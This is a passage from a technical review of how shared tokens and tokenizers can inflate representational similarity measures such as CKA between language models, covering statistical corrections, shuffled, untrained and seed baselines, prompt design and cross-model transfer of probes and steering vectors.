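Controlling for token identity instead of word vectors simply means subtracting from each hidden state the average over all prompts that end in the same token. This solves the problem of the single slope, because every token gets its own adjustment. But it also removes all differences between the averages for different tokens, including any that reflect meaning. This leaves only how each model arranges different contexts for the same word. A prompt with a unique final token is reduced to zero, so the method needs samples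 such as Osman and colleagues' sets of passages, in which every final noun recurs.

A similar idea has worked in a practical setting. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues removed information about a document's source or language from text embeddings. This made the embeddings more useful for measuring document similarity and for clustering.

Regression on word vectors can easily remove too much. If the vectors have at least as many independent dimensions as there are prompts, an ordinary regression can fit the hidden states perfectly and leave no residual. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) warns that the method can also leave some of the target information behind or remove other information along with it.

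*World Properties without World Models* (2026) removes static word vectors from a model's activations with a penalised regression, fitted on training items only, and then tests what a probe can still detect. It includes two useful checks. One removes a random set of directions that accounts for the same amount of variance, to see whether any removal of that size would have had the same effect. The other repeats the regression with the word vectors assigned to the wrong items. The second check would work equally well for kernels, since subtracting a token kernel whose prompts have been shuffled should hardly change the score.

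### Does the correction remove real similarity?

The main objection to subtracting embeddings is that they carry meaning. In GPT-2, the neighbours of "police" include "cops", and two models that both learn this have learned something similar about English. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares token embeddings with people's ratings of 301 words on 28 semantic features. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examines the embeddings of Pythia and OLMo for semantic and syntactic structure. If later layers preserve this structure, subtracting layer 0 removes it from those layers too. Someone testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis could then discard some of the evidence they are looking for.

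The objection is strongest for a model's own layer 0 and hardly applies to the token-identity kernel, which treats "police" and "cops" as no more alike than "police" and "river". The token-count kernel falls in between. Two articles about rivers will both contain the word "river", so this kernel partly reflects topic, and the regression will attribute topic similarity to shared tokens.

Subtracting a model's own embeddings doesn't necessarily remove all its information about word meaning. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that BERT's layer 12 predicts brain activity better than BERT's input embedding does, but has no broad advantage over FastText, a separately trained set of static word vectors. Some of what later layers add may therefore be better information about individual words rather than context.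 Subtracting an independent set of word vectors might isolate context better.

A milder option is to control only for surface features. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tests whether models organise words by how concrete they are, after controlling for word frequency, length and similarity of spelling. The partial correlation was 0.17 to 0.30 in four of the five models and 0.06 in GPT-2. So a semantic pattern can remain after this kind of control, but the control doesn't remove the effect of two texts containing exactly the same token.

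The best reply to the objection is to report both scores, because they answer different questions. The raw score shows how alike the representations are for any reason, which is what matters for moving a probe between models. The corrected score shows how much they agree beyond a stated kernel. Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.50 and each has a CKA of 0.60 with the token-count kernel. The corrected score is then

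$$\frac{0.50 - 0.60^2}{1-0.60^2} \approx 0.22$$

A researcher could conclude that the token counts don't fully explain the agreement, at least if their effect is linear, but not that shared tokens caused the 0.28 drop. Some of that drop may come from similarity of meaning that correlates with shared words. A corrected score of zero also wouldn't prove that the models have nothing else in common. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) notes that its own measure can be zero even when two variables still depend on each other after accounting for a third.

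*Beyond Decodability* (2026) suggests a way to investigate the overlap. Its method predicts a model's hidden states from several features at once, such as word identity and grammatical category, then leaves one out and checks whether the prediction gets worse. If the prediction gets worse without word identity but not without grammatical category, then grammatical category adds nothing beyond word identity. A researcher could do the same with a token kernel and a kernel of human similarity judgements to find out how much each explains that the other doesn't.

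Wu and Khosla's experiments offer a way to test a token-count correction. They swapped the roles in sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" for one model but not the other. The words stayed the same and agreement between the models hardly changed, so Wu and Khosla conclude that the agreement depends largely on shared words. A token-count correction should therefore remove much of the agreement on such sentences. When they altered negation instead, agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Altering negation changes a few words as well as the meaning, but the drop grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the models represented more than the words. A good correction should leave some of the agreement on those sentences.

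## What baseline should a score be compared with?

The right baseline depends on which explanation one wants to rule out. A CKA of 0.60 can be high, or it can be lower than the CKA of two matrices of random numbers. A baseline keeps some of what the two models share and removes the rest, so a score above it rules out only explanations based on what it kept.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it helps to rule out |
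|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the inputs freely | Each model's own hidden states | Inflation from width, small samples and searching over layers |
| Shuffle only among prompts with the same final token | The same, plus the match between final tokens | Agreement due to final tokens |
| Untrained copies of both models | The inputs, tokenizers and architectures | Agreement that needs no learning |
| Another training run with a new seed | Everything except the random numbers | Run-to-run variation as the reason for a low score |
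| The score at layer 0 | Final tokens and learned embeddings | Agreement that was there before any layer ran |

### Why bigger models score higher

A shuffled baseline is the score recomputed after the rows of model B's table of hidden states are put in random order and model A's table is left unchanged. This shuffling pairs each text's hidden state in one model with a different text's hidden state in the other. Gröger and colleagues built a general correction on this idea because they had found two ways in which larger models score higher without being more alike.

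One is width. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have $n$ rows each, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ columns of independent noise with variance 1. If $\tilde C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ after centring, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x\,d_y}{n-1}$$

This is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant, and it isn't zero. For two models of equal width $d$, it leads to the chance score of about $d/(d+n)$ given earlier for random tables. In Gröger and colleagues' main comparison, the width ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so pure noise would score from about 0.16 to about 0.89.

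The inflation remains when the models have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for two noisy copies of one signal and a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, even if the true CKA is below 1. For example, if the true value is 0.25, the measured value would be about 0.63 when the width equals the number of inputs and 0.92 when it is eight times as large. Mutual k-NN is much less affected. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

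Depth can also inflate a score. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best, as Huh and colleagues did. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. The search also favours layers with high chance scores, such as those whose hidden states vary along many directions.

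### The calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the score in the form that the study will report, such as the maximum over all layer pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs for one model, using the same order at every layer, and compute the same summary again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and read off a threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, $\tau$ is the 191st lowest of the 201 values.
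4. Rescale the real score so that $\tau$ becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if $\tau$ is 0.50, and 0.56 if $\tau$ is 0.10. Using the same shuffled order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled maximum comes from the same kind of search as the real maximum. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation.

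They then repeated Huh and colleagues' test on 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with how well the language model predicts text.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
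| Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears, while agreement about neighbours remains. Global convergence here means the trend for better language models to have more of their overall geometry in common with image models. The evidence for that trend weakened, although the remaining correlation of 0.45 for ordinary linear CKA is not negligible. The similarity itself persisted, with all 204 pairs still scoring significantly above the shuffled baseline on both global and local measures.

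*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applies the same calibration to 204 such pairs and disputes the contrast between local and global similarity. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items with the least total distance, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also tends to rise with model size after calibration. The paper concludes that models agree on which items are related, both locally and globally, but agree much less on exact distances.

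That measure may not be very global, though. The tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. That may be why the overlap has a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual k-NN.

### Shuffling breaks the shared tokens too

When two language models read the same text, shuffling destroys the match in their tokens along with any match in meaning. There is no token match to destroy when one model sees a picture and the other reads its caption.

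In the six-prompt example, the prompts end in a, a, b, b, c, c, and two models with unrelated orthogonal embeddings have a CKA of 1. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, give the exact average of CKA over all random orders of the inputs:

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}K_A\ \operatorname{tr}K_B}{(n-1)\,\lVert K_A\rVert_F\,\lVert K_B\rVert_F}$$

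Here $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the centred kernel matrices and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal. For the six prompts, the baseline is $4\cdot 4/(5\cdot 8) = 0.40$, so the models score far above it even though they share only the tokenizer. Six prompts are too few for a significance test, because one shuffle in 15 restores the original pairing. With twelve prompts in six pairs, only one shuffle in 10,395 does.

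A significant result therefore doesn't rule out shared tokens as the explanation. This limit applies to both the newcomer's permutation test on cross-family pairs and the calibrated score. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA, which also stays at 1 in this example.

In one of their own experiments, however, calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they passed the same random inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks. This is surprising, since a random linear map roughly preserves which inputs are similar, and shuffling should break that match. Perhaps the inputs had so many more dimensions than the networks' outputs that little of the inputs' structure got through. The result may not apply to language models, because inputs made of Gaussian noise contain no repeats, whereas prompts do. The randomised language models in *From Representations to Computational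 Trajectories* scored well above zero under debiased CKA.

Free shuffling is more informative when the inputs share little surface text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses models that were each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and training texts. It runs translations of the same sentences through the models and compares CKA for matched sentences with CKA after shuffling, across 36 language pairs. A shared tokenizer can't produce a gap between the two scores, although names, numbers and relative sentence length can survive translation and could contribute to it. The paper uses one shuffle per language pair, which gives a rough baseline but no useful p-value.

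### Shuffling among prompts with the same ending

Shuffling prompts only among those with the same final token keeps the token match in the baseline. This kind of restricted permutation is standard for grouped data, and Gröger and colleagues recommend it for clustered inputs, where free shuffling can give misleading p-values. Here it also changes the null hypothesis, which becomes that the two models' hidden states are independent given the prompt's final token.

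With the six prompts, this means swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, or 5 with 6. None of these swaps changes the token pattern, so a score that depends only on tokens stays at 1 in every shuffle and can't exceed the baseline. The other two rows of the table use models like those in the previous section, which add a second pairing of the prompts to the token pairing.

| What the models contain | CKA | Average after free shuffling | Average after restricted shuffling |
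|---|---|---|---|
| The token pairing only | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The token pairing, plus a different second pairing in each | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| The token pairing, plus the same second pairing in both | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

All three scores are above the average for free shuffling. Only the last is above the average for restricted shuffling, and that is the only case in which the models agree on something besides the tokens.

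Restricted shuffling can't move a prompt whose final token is unique, so if few prompts in the sample share a final token, the baseline is close to the real score and the test has very little power. At layer 0, the restricted baseline always equals the real score, even if the models have learned similar embeddings, because a hidden state there depends only on the final token. The test therefore measures similarity in how the models represent context. Earlier words in the prompt can still raise the real score above the baseline, because attention carries information about them into the final hidden state and restricted shuffling doesn't keep them matched across the models. If the tokenizers differ, each group should contain prompts that share a final token under both.

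Related work already restricts shuffles. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) study attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and shuffle labels only within each layer so that differences between layers don't create a spurious effect.

The closest example in a comparison of representations comes from Gjølbye and colleagues, who gave image models pictures of 1,561 written words, names and made-up words, and compared the resulting representations with those of text and speech models. For a baseline that controlled for word length, they shuffled words only among others of equal length, 1,000 times. Every pair of models scored above this baseline, including pairs with an untrained image model.

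An untrained model has no information about what words mean, so its agreement must come from their form. Shuffling words of equal length still breaks any match in spelling, and Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline doesn't control for everything about word form. They also found that MAE-H, an image model whose representations of words showed no sign of meaning, had a CKA of 0.54 with another image model, SigLIP2-B. DINOv3-7B, which did group words by meaning, scored 0.48 with the same model. A shuffle restricted by final token similarly wouldn't control for anything else that prompts have in common.

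### Untrained networks

An untrained copy of a model has the same architecture and tokenizer but random parameters. Its embeddings still distinguish tokens from one another but have no learned geometry, so it can show how much agreement arises without learning.

Comparison with an untrained model works well in Gjølbye and colleagues' tests of single models. In their untrained image model, a word's ten nearest neighbours included a word that differed by one letter 33% of the time, compared with 0.6% by chance. A country's ten nearest neighbours included its capital only 1.7% of the time, compared with 60% in the trained DINOv3-H. Visual form can therefore explain many of the spelling matches but hardly any of the capital matches.

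Untrained baselines are harder to interpret when the score compares two models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base, which have different tokenizers, and then compared randomly initialised versions of both. These are the middle-layer results:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
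| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Mutual k-NN | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

CKA and Procrustes scores are high for the untrained models and low for the trained ones, as if training had destroyed a close match. Mutual k-NN gives the opposite order. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with very large values that dominate CKA and Procrustes more strongly in trained models. That could explain why the trained score is low, but not why the untrained score is so high.

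The small number of inputs probably explains the untrained models' CKA of 0.81. The test material was 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms, so there were at most 48 items. The hidden states have 896 dimensions in Qwen2-0.5B and 768 in FLAN-T5-base. Two matrices of pure noise, one 48 × 896 and the other 48 × 768, would have a CKA of about 0.95. The untrained models scored lower than that, so their score is no evidence of a real match.

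The formula for the shuffled average links the two explanations. If a model's hidden states vary along many directions, the trace of its kernel matrix is large compared with the norm, and the baseline is high. If one outlier direction dominates in both models, the trace and norm are almost equal, and the baseline is near its minimum of $1/(n-1)$. For 48 items this minimum is 0.021, and the trained models scored below it. The apparent reversal could be a difference between two chance levels, with no real similarity in either condition. Computing debiased CKA, or a shuffled baseline for each condition, would test this.

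Mutual k-NN is more trustworthy here because its chance level doesn't depend on width or outliers in this way. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, and Cárdenas Piepereit chose to rely on mutual k-NN only after seeing the CKA results.

In Usama and Chang's larger comparison, untrained models also had higher CKA than trained ones, and they agreed on more of their five nearest neighbours (59.2%, compared with 43.5% for trained models). Small-sample bias in CKA can't explain the difference in neighbour agreement.

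The inputs may explain why the studies' results differ. Usama and Chang used 800 whole problems from four benchmarks, and many of these problems share words and formatting. Untrained layers still mix those shared tokens, so two untrained models can both place similarly worded problems close together. Cárdenas Piepereit chose concept pairs that look unlike each other, which leaves little surface similarity to make untrained models' representations alike. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies also differ in architecture, since FLAN-T5's encoder attends in both directions.

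Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart. That may be true of the overall score, but the trained models could still have learned something in common. Training could replace a strong match based on wording with a weaker one based on meaning. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would then give a negative number and hide what the models had both learned.

### Another run with a new seed

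Shuffled and untrained models help researchers judge whether a score is higher than trivial factors alone would make it. Researchers also need to know how high a score can realistically go, which they can estimate by comparing training runs that share a tokenizer, data and architecture but use different random seeds. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) computes CKA between all pairs of seeds within each training condition as this kind of reference, and Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted a seed baseline from their measure of disagreement.

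Suppose two runs with the same tokenizer score 0.70 and two runs with different tokenizers score 0.65. Changing the tokenizer then lowers the score by only 0.05. Without the same-tokenizer score as a baseline, one might attribute the whole gap between 0.65 and 1 to the tokenizer.

A baseline from models trained with different seeds depends on what the seed changes. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses two control models with different seeds but the same data order, so they differ only in random masking and dropout. This is a good control for noise in that study, but models trained from different starting weights would probably be less alike.

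*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 between seeds, but these compare tables of the CKA between each model's own layers. Two models can have the same pattern of similarity between their own layers even if they represent texts differently. The correlations therefore show that this pattern is stable across seeds, but they can't serve as a ceiling for similarity between models.

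### The score at layer 0

A plot of similarity by depth can include the layer-0 score as a horizontal line. For hidden states taken at the last token, this score reflects both the match in final tokens and any similarity between the models' learned embeddings. If a later layer scores higher, the models have gained some agreement since the input, but this may reflect earlier words that attention has brought in.

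A score below the line is harder to interpret. The layers may have added some agreement of another kind but weakened the token pattern enough that the score still fell. Width-related bias can also change from layer to layer, so the comparison is safer with debiased or calibrated scores.

The embedding-layer score is useless as a baseline if every prompt ends in the same token, as may have happened in Usama and Chang's study. Their embedding-layer score was 0.000, so using it as the baseline would attribute all of the 0.944 measured in the middle of the network to the layers, including any part that comes from the words in the problems.

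For such prompts, a token-count kernel gives a better baseline. At each layer, the baseline is the product of the two models' CKA scores with that kernel, as in the regression correction. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.70, the CKA between the models expected from token counts alone is 0.42. The baseline falls in layers where the models' hidden states reflect token counts less.

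## Which prompts, models and tests keep shared tokens from producing the match?

No single design completely prevents shared tokens from producing the match, but several remove a known part of their effect before researchers compute a score. Unlike subtracting a token kernel afterwards, this doesn't require estimating how much of the token pattern each layer contains. Choosing suitable prompts is the easiest first step.

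| Choice of prompts | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt ends in the same token | The match between final tokens | The match between earlier words |
| Texts end at the same character | Endings that differ between tokenizers | Shared final words |
| Each model reads a different wording | Most identical tokens | Words common to both versions, and patterns of repetition that survive the rewording |
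| Prompts cover one narrow topic | Agreement about broad topics | Finer categories, function words and text length |

### Prompts that end alike

If every prompt ends in the same token, the last-token vectors at layer 0 are identical and can't produce a match. In later layers, the last-token hidden state for prompt $i$ is $e + c_i$, where $e$ is the embedding of that shared token and $c_i$ is the sum of the updates from the layers so far. Centring removes $e$, so the score depends only on how the updates differ between prompts.

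In the first layer, those differences come entirely from attention to earlier words. They may be tiny, but CKA doesn't depend on scale. The score can therefore be undefined at layer 0 and high at layer 1 just because both models received the same words.

The earlier words also remain detectable much deeper in the network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) looked for prompts whose last-token hidden states nearly coincide in the final layer. The closest pairs included pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end, and even these were clearly separated, at distances of 1.274 and 1.146.

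When tokenizers differ, the texts also need to end at the same character. Based on the average sentence lengths given earlier, a 512-token excerpt for Qwen2.5 contains about 15% more English text than one for LLaMA, so the two excerpts would end at different words. The best place to cut is the end of a word, since a fragment such as "overni" may split in unusual ways. However, both models then read the same final word, which brings back the match between final tokens. Adding the same closing line to every text can remove this match.

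### Different words for the same content

Synonyms, paraphrases and translations help only if the two models read different versions. If both read the same paraphrases, they still share every word.

Giving two models differently worded versions of the same prompts can still preserve the token pattern, because CKA compares relations between prompts rather than the words themselves. Suppose model A reads six prompts that end in "big", "big", "cold", "cold", "fast" and "fast", and model B reads versions that always replace "big" with "large", "cold" with "chilly" and "fast" with "quick". B's prompts form the same three pairs, so with orthonormal embeddings, CKA at layer 0 is still 1. To break the pattern, the replacements have to vary within each pair, for example "large" in one prompt and "huge" in the other.

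Translation also leaves repeated words in place, since two English passages about a "river" will usually both contain "Fluss" in German. This weakens Wolfram and Schein's English–German test somewhat, but repeated words should matter most in early layers, so the peak they found in the middle layers is still hard to explain this way.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) changes the script instead, giving a Gemma model the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters. It reports that the two versions differ in length by only one or two tokens on average, and that this difference doesn't predict how many internal features they share ($r = 0.055$). The paper concludes that this rules out tokenization as an explanation, but the result only makes length an unlikely one. Sentences that share a word in Latin script still share one in Cyrillic, because the change of script replaces words consistently.

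Paraphrases vary more, but they can keep many of the original words. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* paraphrases "We must carefully observe the rules" as "The rules must be followed with care", which retains "the", "rules" and "must". The paper also matches sentences by grammar instead of meaning, pairing the original with "We can barely see the stars". When the hidden states of the last six tokens were joined, these grammar-matched sets had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, on a scale where unrelated sets score 0. Sentence structure can produce agreement even when the content words differ, so a paraphrase control should vary the structure too.

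Stricter controls tend to leave weaker effects. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* tested whether four models place related concepts closer together than random pairs, and ran the same test on synonyms. The words in each pair had dissimilar spellings. Related concepts passed at every tested layer in Qwen2 and Mistral. Synonyms passed at every tested layer only in Mistral and failed in the middle layers of the other three models. With only 12 pairs of each kind, a failure could easily reflect low statistical power.

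The best design crosses word form with meaning, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* does for single models. It compares four kinds of sentence pair and calculates

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

where $M$ is the average similarity. A positive value means that a shared word raises similarity more than a shared meaning does. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two terms of the numerator were 0.117 and 0.076, and $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ was 0.45. The same design would work across models if each read one sentence from every pair.

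The paper has weaker evidence for its conclusion that models do more than inherit this effect from their embeddings. It requires $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ inside the model to exceed the value for the token embeddings, which was 0.71 to 0.88. GPT-2's $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ falls so far with depth that most of its layers don't meet this criterion, so inheritance remains a plausible explanation.

### One topic at a time

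A sample that mixes cooking, football and tax law can produce a high similarity score because any competent model separates those topics. The Re-Align Challenge at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, shows how much this kind of agreement can matter for vision models. Entrants chose 1,000 images on which about 141 models would agree as little as possible, and were scored on 1 minus the average CKA between models.

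The winning entry used only dogs and their wild relatives. Its write-up, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, reports a score of 0.5544, or an average CKA of about 0.45. The lowest score it lists is 0.393, or a CKA of about 0.61.

The reasoning behind the entry applies directly to tokens. Write the hidden states as $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the average for that input's class and $W$ is what remains. If $H$ is the matrix that performs the centring, the centred kernel matrix is

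$$K_c = H\left(MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top\right)H$$

If all the inputs belong to one class, every row of $M$ is the same, so $HM = 0$. The only remaining term is $HWW^\top H$, which describes differences within the class. If classes are defined by the final token, this happens when every prompt ends with the same token.

The accompanying abstract, *Dogs aren't Cars*, overstates the effect of the restriction when it says that it removes the categorical signal entirely. The images came from 118 dog breeds and 7 kinds of wild canid, so models that recognise these categories can still have similar representations. Part of the drop in the winning score also comes from the team's search of 6,250 images for the set that lowered CKA most among 25 test models. Comparing a random sample of dogs with a random mixed sample of the same size would show the effect of the restriction alone.

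The closest result for text comes from Nayeem and Rafiei, who repeated their comparison of first names within single gender and ethnic groups. Across all names, CKA was 0.150 higher between models of the same family than between models of different families. Within the groups, this gap was 0.102 to 0.133. Agreement about broad categories of names can't account for most of the family effect, although ordinary CKA is biased upward in small samples, which may have narrowed the gap within groups. Each name appeared once, as a single token, so repeated tokens can't explain the effect either.

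### Crossing tokenizers with training data

Prompt controls don't show whether similarity comes from the tokenizer or from shared training data. For that, a researcher needs the four kinds of model pair set out earlier. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be their average similarity scores:

| | Same training data | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same tokenizer** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Different tokenizers** | $c$ | $d$ |

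The effect of sharing a tokenizer is $a-c$ when the data are the same and $b-d$ when they differ. The effect of sharing data is $a-b$ when the models use the same tokenizer and $c-d$ when they use different ones.

A clearly positive difference between the two tokenizer effects, $(a-c)-(b-d)$, would suggest that the tokenizer acts partly through learned geometry. Token identity depends only on the texts and the tokenizer, so it should raise $a$ and $b$ about equally. Similar embeddings require similar token statistics, so they should raise $a$ more than $b$. The comparison works only if the scores are well below 1, since two scores near the maximum can't differ much.

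*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) has models that could be used for a multilingual version of this comparison. Its 39 models were each trained on one or two of five languages, and they use seven tokenizers between them. One tokenizer's vocabulary covers 419 languages, and another's covers only the five. The training texts went through the same quality filter, which removes one common difference between languages. Two models with the same tokenizer but different languages would belong in cell $b$, though at least one of them would not have been trained on the language of any given test text.

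Released models only approximate the comparisons needed, so it helps to match them on other features. Wu, Zhao and Chen checked whether Pythia models give similar predictions just because none is instruction-tuned. Other pairs of base models, involving GPT-2-XL, OPT-6.7B and OLMo-2-7B, averaged a similarity of 0.23, about the same as the overall average of 0.22. Pythia models trained on identical data averaged 0.48, so being base models doesn't explain their similarity.

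*Frozen embeddings* would separate token identity from geometry more directly. If two models train on top of the same fixed embedding table, their kernel matrices at layer 0 are identical for any text, and any later drop in similarity must come from the layers. If each model has its own fixed table of random vectors, the models share only the token pattern. Comparing the later layers in the two setups would show how much a common geometry contributes to the match. A fixed random table might make the models worse at predicting text, which would limit how far the result applies to ordinary models.

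Researchers may also accidentally compare models that share embeddings. Lee and colleagues suggest starting the training of a large model with the token embeddings of a smaller one to save money. Models built this way could match at layer 0 because of inherited embeddings, even if their later training data had nothing in common.

*False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) varies which overlapping tokens the two languages share in bilingual models: all of them, none, only those with similar meanings, or only those with dissimilar meanings. In a middle layer, tokens with similar meanings in the two languages were closer together than tokens with dissimilar meanings in nearly every condition. This held even when the languages shared no tokens, so shared vectors are not necessary for aligned meanings. The same manipulation would not control for shared tokens in a comparison between models. Renumbering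 one model's vocabulary leaves CKA unchanged, because prompts that shared a token still share one.

*Byte-level models*, which read text one byte at a time, don't remove the problem either. They all use essentially the same tokenizer, which has very few distinct tokens. If English prompts ended at random letters, about 6.6% of prompt pairs would end in the same letter, and the rough formula for debiased CKA would give a score above 0.99 at layer 0 for two models of width 4,096 with unrelated embeddings. But the tokenizer would be the same for every pair of models, so it couldn't explain why some pairs score higher than others.

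Vera Zúñiga suggests byte-level anchors as an alternative to a shared word list for lining up models with different tokenizers. One version would compare hidden states only at points in the text where both tokenizers complete a token.

### Do transfer tests escape the problem?

A transfer test checks whether something built for one model works in another. Transfer can succeed through shared tokens alone, even though the test seems more demanding than a similarity score because it requires a practical result.

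Suppose two models have unrelated random embeddings. Their token vectors are almost certainly linearly independent as long as there are fewer tokens than dimensions. A linear map $T$ can then satisfy

$$T e_v^A = e_v^B$$

for every token $v$ used to fit it. With 500 tokens and a width of 2,048, the map is effectively a lookup table that turns model A's vector for "river" into model B's. A probe that detects "river" will transfer perfectly, although the two models arrange their tokens in unrelated ways. The remedy is to test the map on tokens that were absent when fitting it. If transfer still works, the models' geometry must be similar, but the similarity could still come from the embeddings.

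In the most demanding transfer test of the newcomer's experiment, described earlier, a classifier predicted the next token from Llama 3.2 3B's last hidden state and got 63.4% right, the native score. When a linear map carried over hidden states from the 1B model instead, the classifier got 58.9% right, or 93% of the native score. Maps restricted to 4 directions reached only 30% of the native score, and those restricted to 256 reached 81%, so the transfer needs the two spaces to match across many directions. The small Llama models' unembedding matrices have a correlation of 0.94, so we would expect such a match near the output even if the middle layers worked differently.

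The best accuracy for a map from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 1.5B was only 4.9%, tested on the 500 most frequent of the 83,499 strings that the two vocabularies share. That is almost half of the estimated ceiling of 10.3%, which is based on how often the two models agree about the next token.

The ceiling itself looks wrong. Classifiers trained separately on the two models had accuracies of 66.8% and 75.3%. If they had the same target tokens at the same positions, both would have been right at least 66.8 + 75.3 − 100 = 42.1% of the time. So the targets or positions must have differed. Cutting texts at a fixed number of tokens would cause this mismatch, and scoring each model against its own predictions might too. Either way, 4.9% is weak evidence about whether Gemma and Qwen represent text differently.

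Easier tasks gave mixed results. A probe for sports news was 97% accurate after transfer between the Llama models, compared with 98.6% for a native probe, but only 71% accurate between Gemma and Qwen. For sentiment, accuracy after transfer between Gemma and Qwen was near chance. Sports articles contain telltale words such as "coach", so even a successful transfer may reflect vocabulary. A classifier using only word counts would show how much accuracy is possible from vocabulary alone.

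#### Steering vectors

Lee and colleagues' steering test relies on token geometry by design. They took the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens in a source model and a target model and fitted the linear map $A$ that best turns one set into the other. They then applied this map to a steering vector $v_S$ from the source model and added the result to the target's hidden state:

$$h_T^{(i+1)} = h_T^{(i)} + F_T^{(i)}\big(h_T^{(i)}\big) + \alpha A v_S$$

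Here $F_T^{(i)}$ computes the layer's ordinary update and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vectors came from Llama 3's 1B and 3B models and covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In most cases, they changed the 8B model's answers much as its own steering vectors did. Transfer between GPT-2 models also reduced toxic text about as well as native steering in most cases.

The 100,000 tokens far outnumber the dimensions here, so the map can't act as a lookup table and fits well only if the two models have similar geometry. Lee and colleagues explain that similar geometry is enough for steering vectors to transfer because adding a token's unembedding vector to the last hidden state makes that token more likely, and the residual stream can carry a vector added earlier through to the end. One transferred vector for short-sighted choices lay close to words such as "simpler" and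 "immediate". Successful steering shows that a direction favours similar words in both models. The layers in between could still compute quite differently, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to reuse a steering vector.

#### Different tokenizers, and a stricter test

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* trained a small neural network to map one model's hidden states to another's, rather than fitting the map on unembeddings. It then tested whether the network's output for a new question was closest to that question among 20 candidates. Accuracy was 45% to 50% for the three pairs drawn from Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, but only 5%, the chance level, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. The three successful pairs show that a map can generalise to new questions, but recognising a question among 20 may require only a few distinctive words.

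The researcher then inserted the converted hidden states into the target model as that model generated text. A trial succeeded if the generated text was closest to the original question. This happened in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question ($p = 0.047$). It never happened with Mistral as the target. The p-value is too low because the test treated the 30 trials as independent, when they were three attempts at each of ten questions.

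In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) fine-tune a model on a single altered example and measure how the change spreads to other sentences. In one experiment, they trained RoBERTa-large to prefer "tall" to "taller" in one sentence, then tested other words ending in "-er". In an untrained copy, which has no learned representations, the change spread only to words that shared tokens with the example. In the trained model, it spread mainly to words of the same grammatical type, so the change to "taller" affected other comparatives more than nouns such as "teacher".

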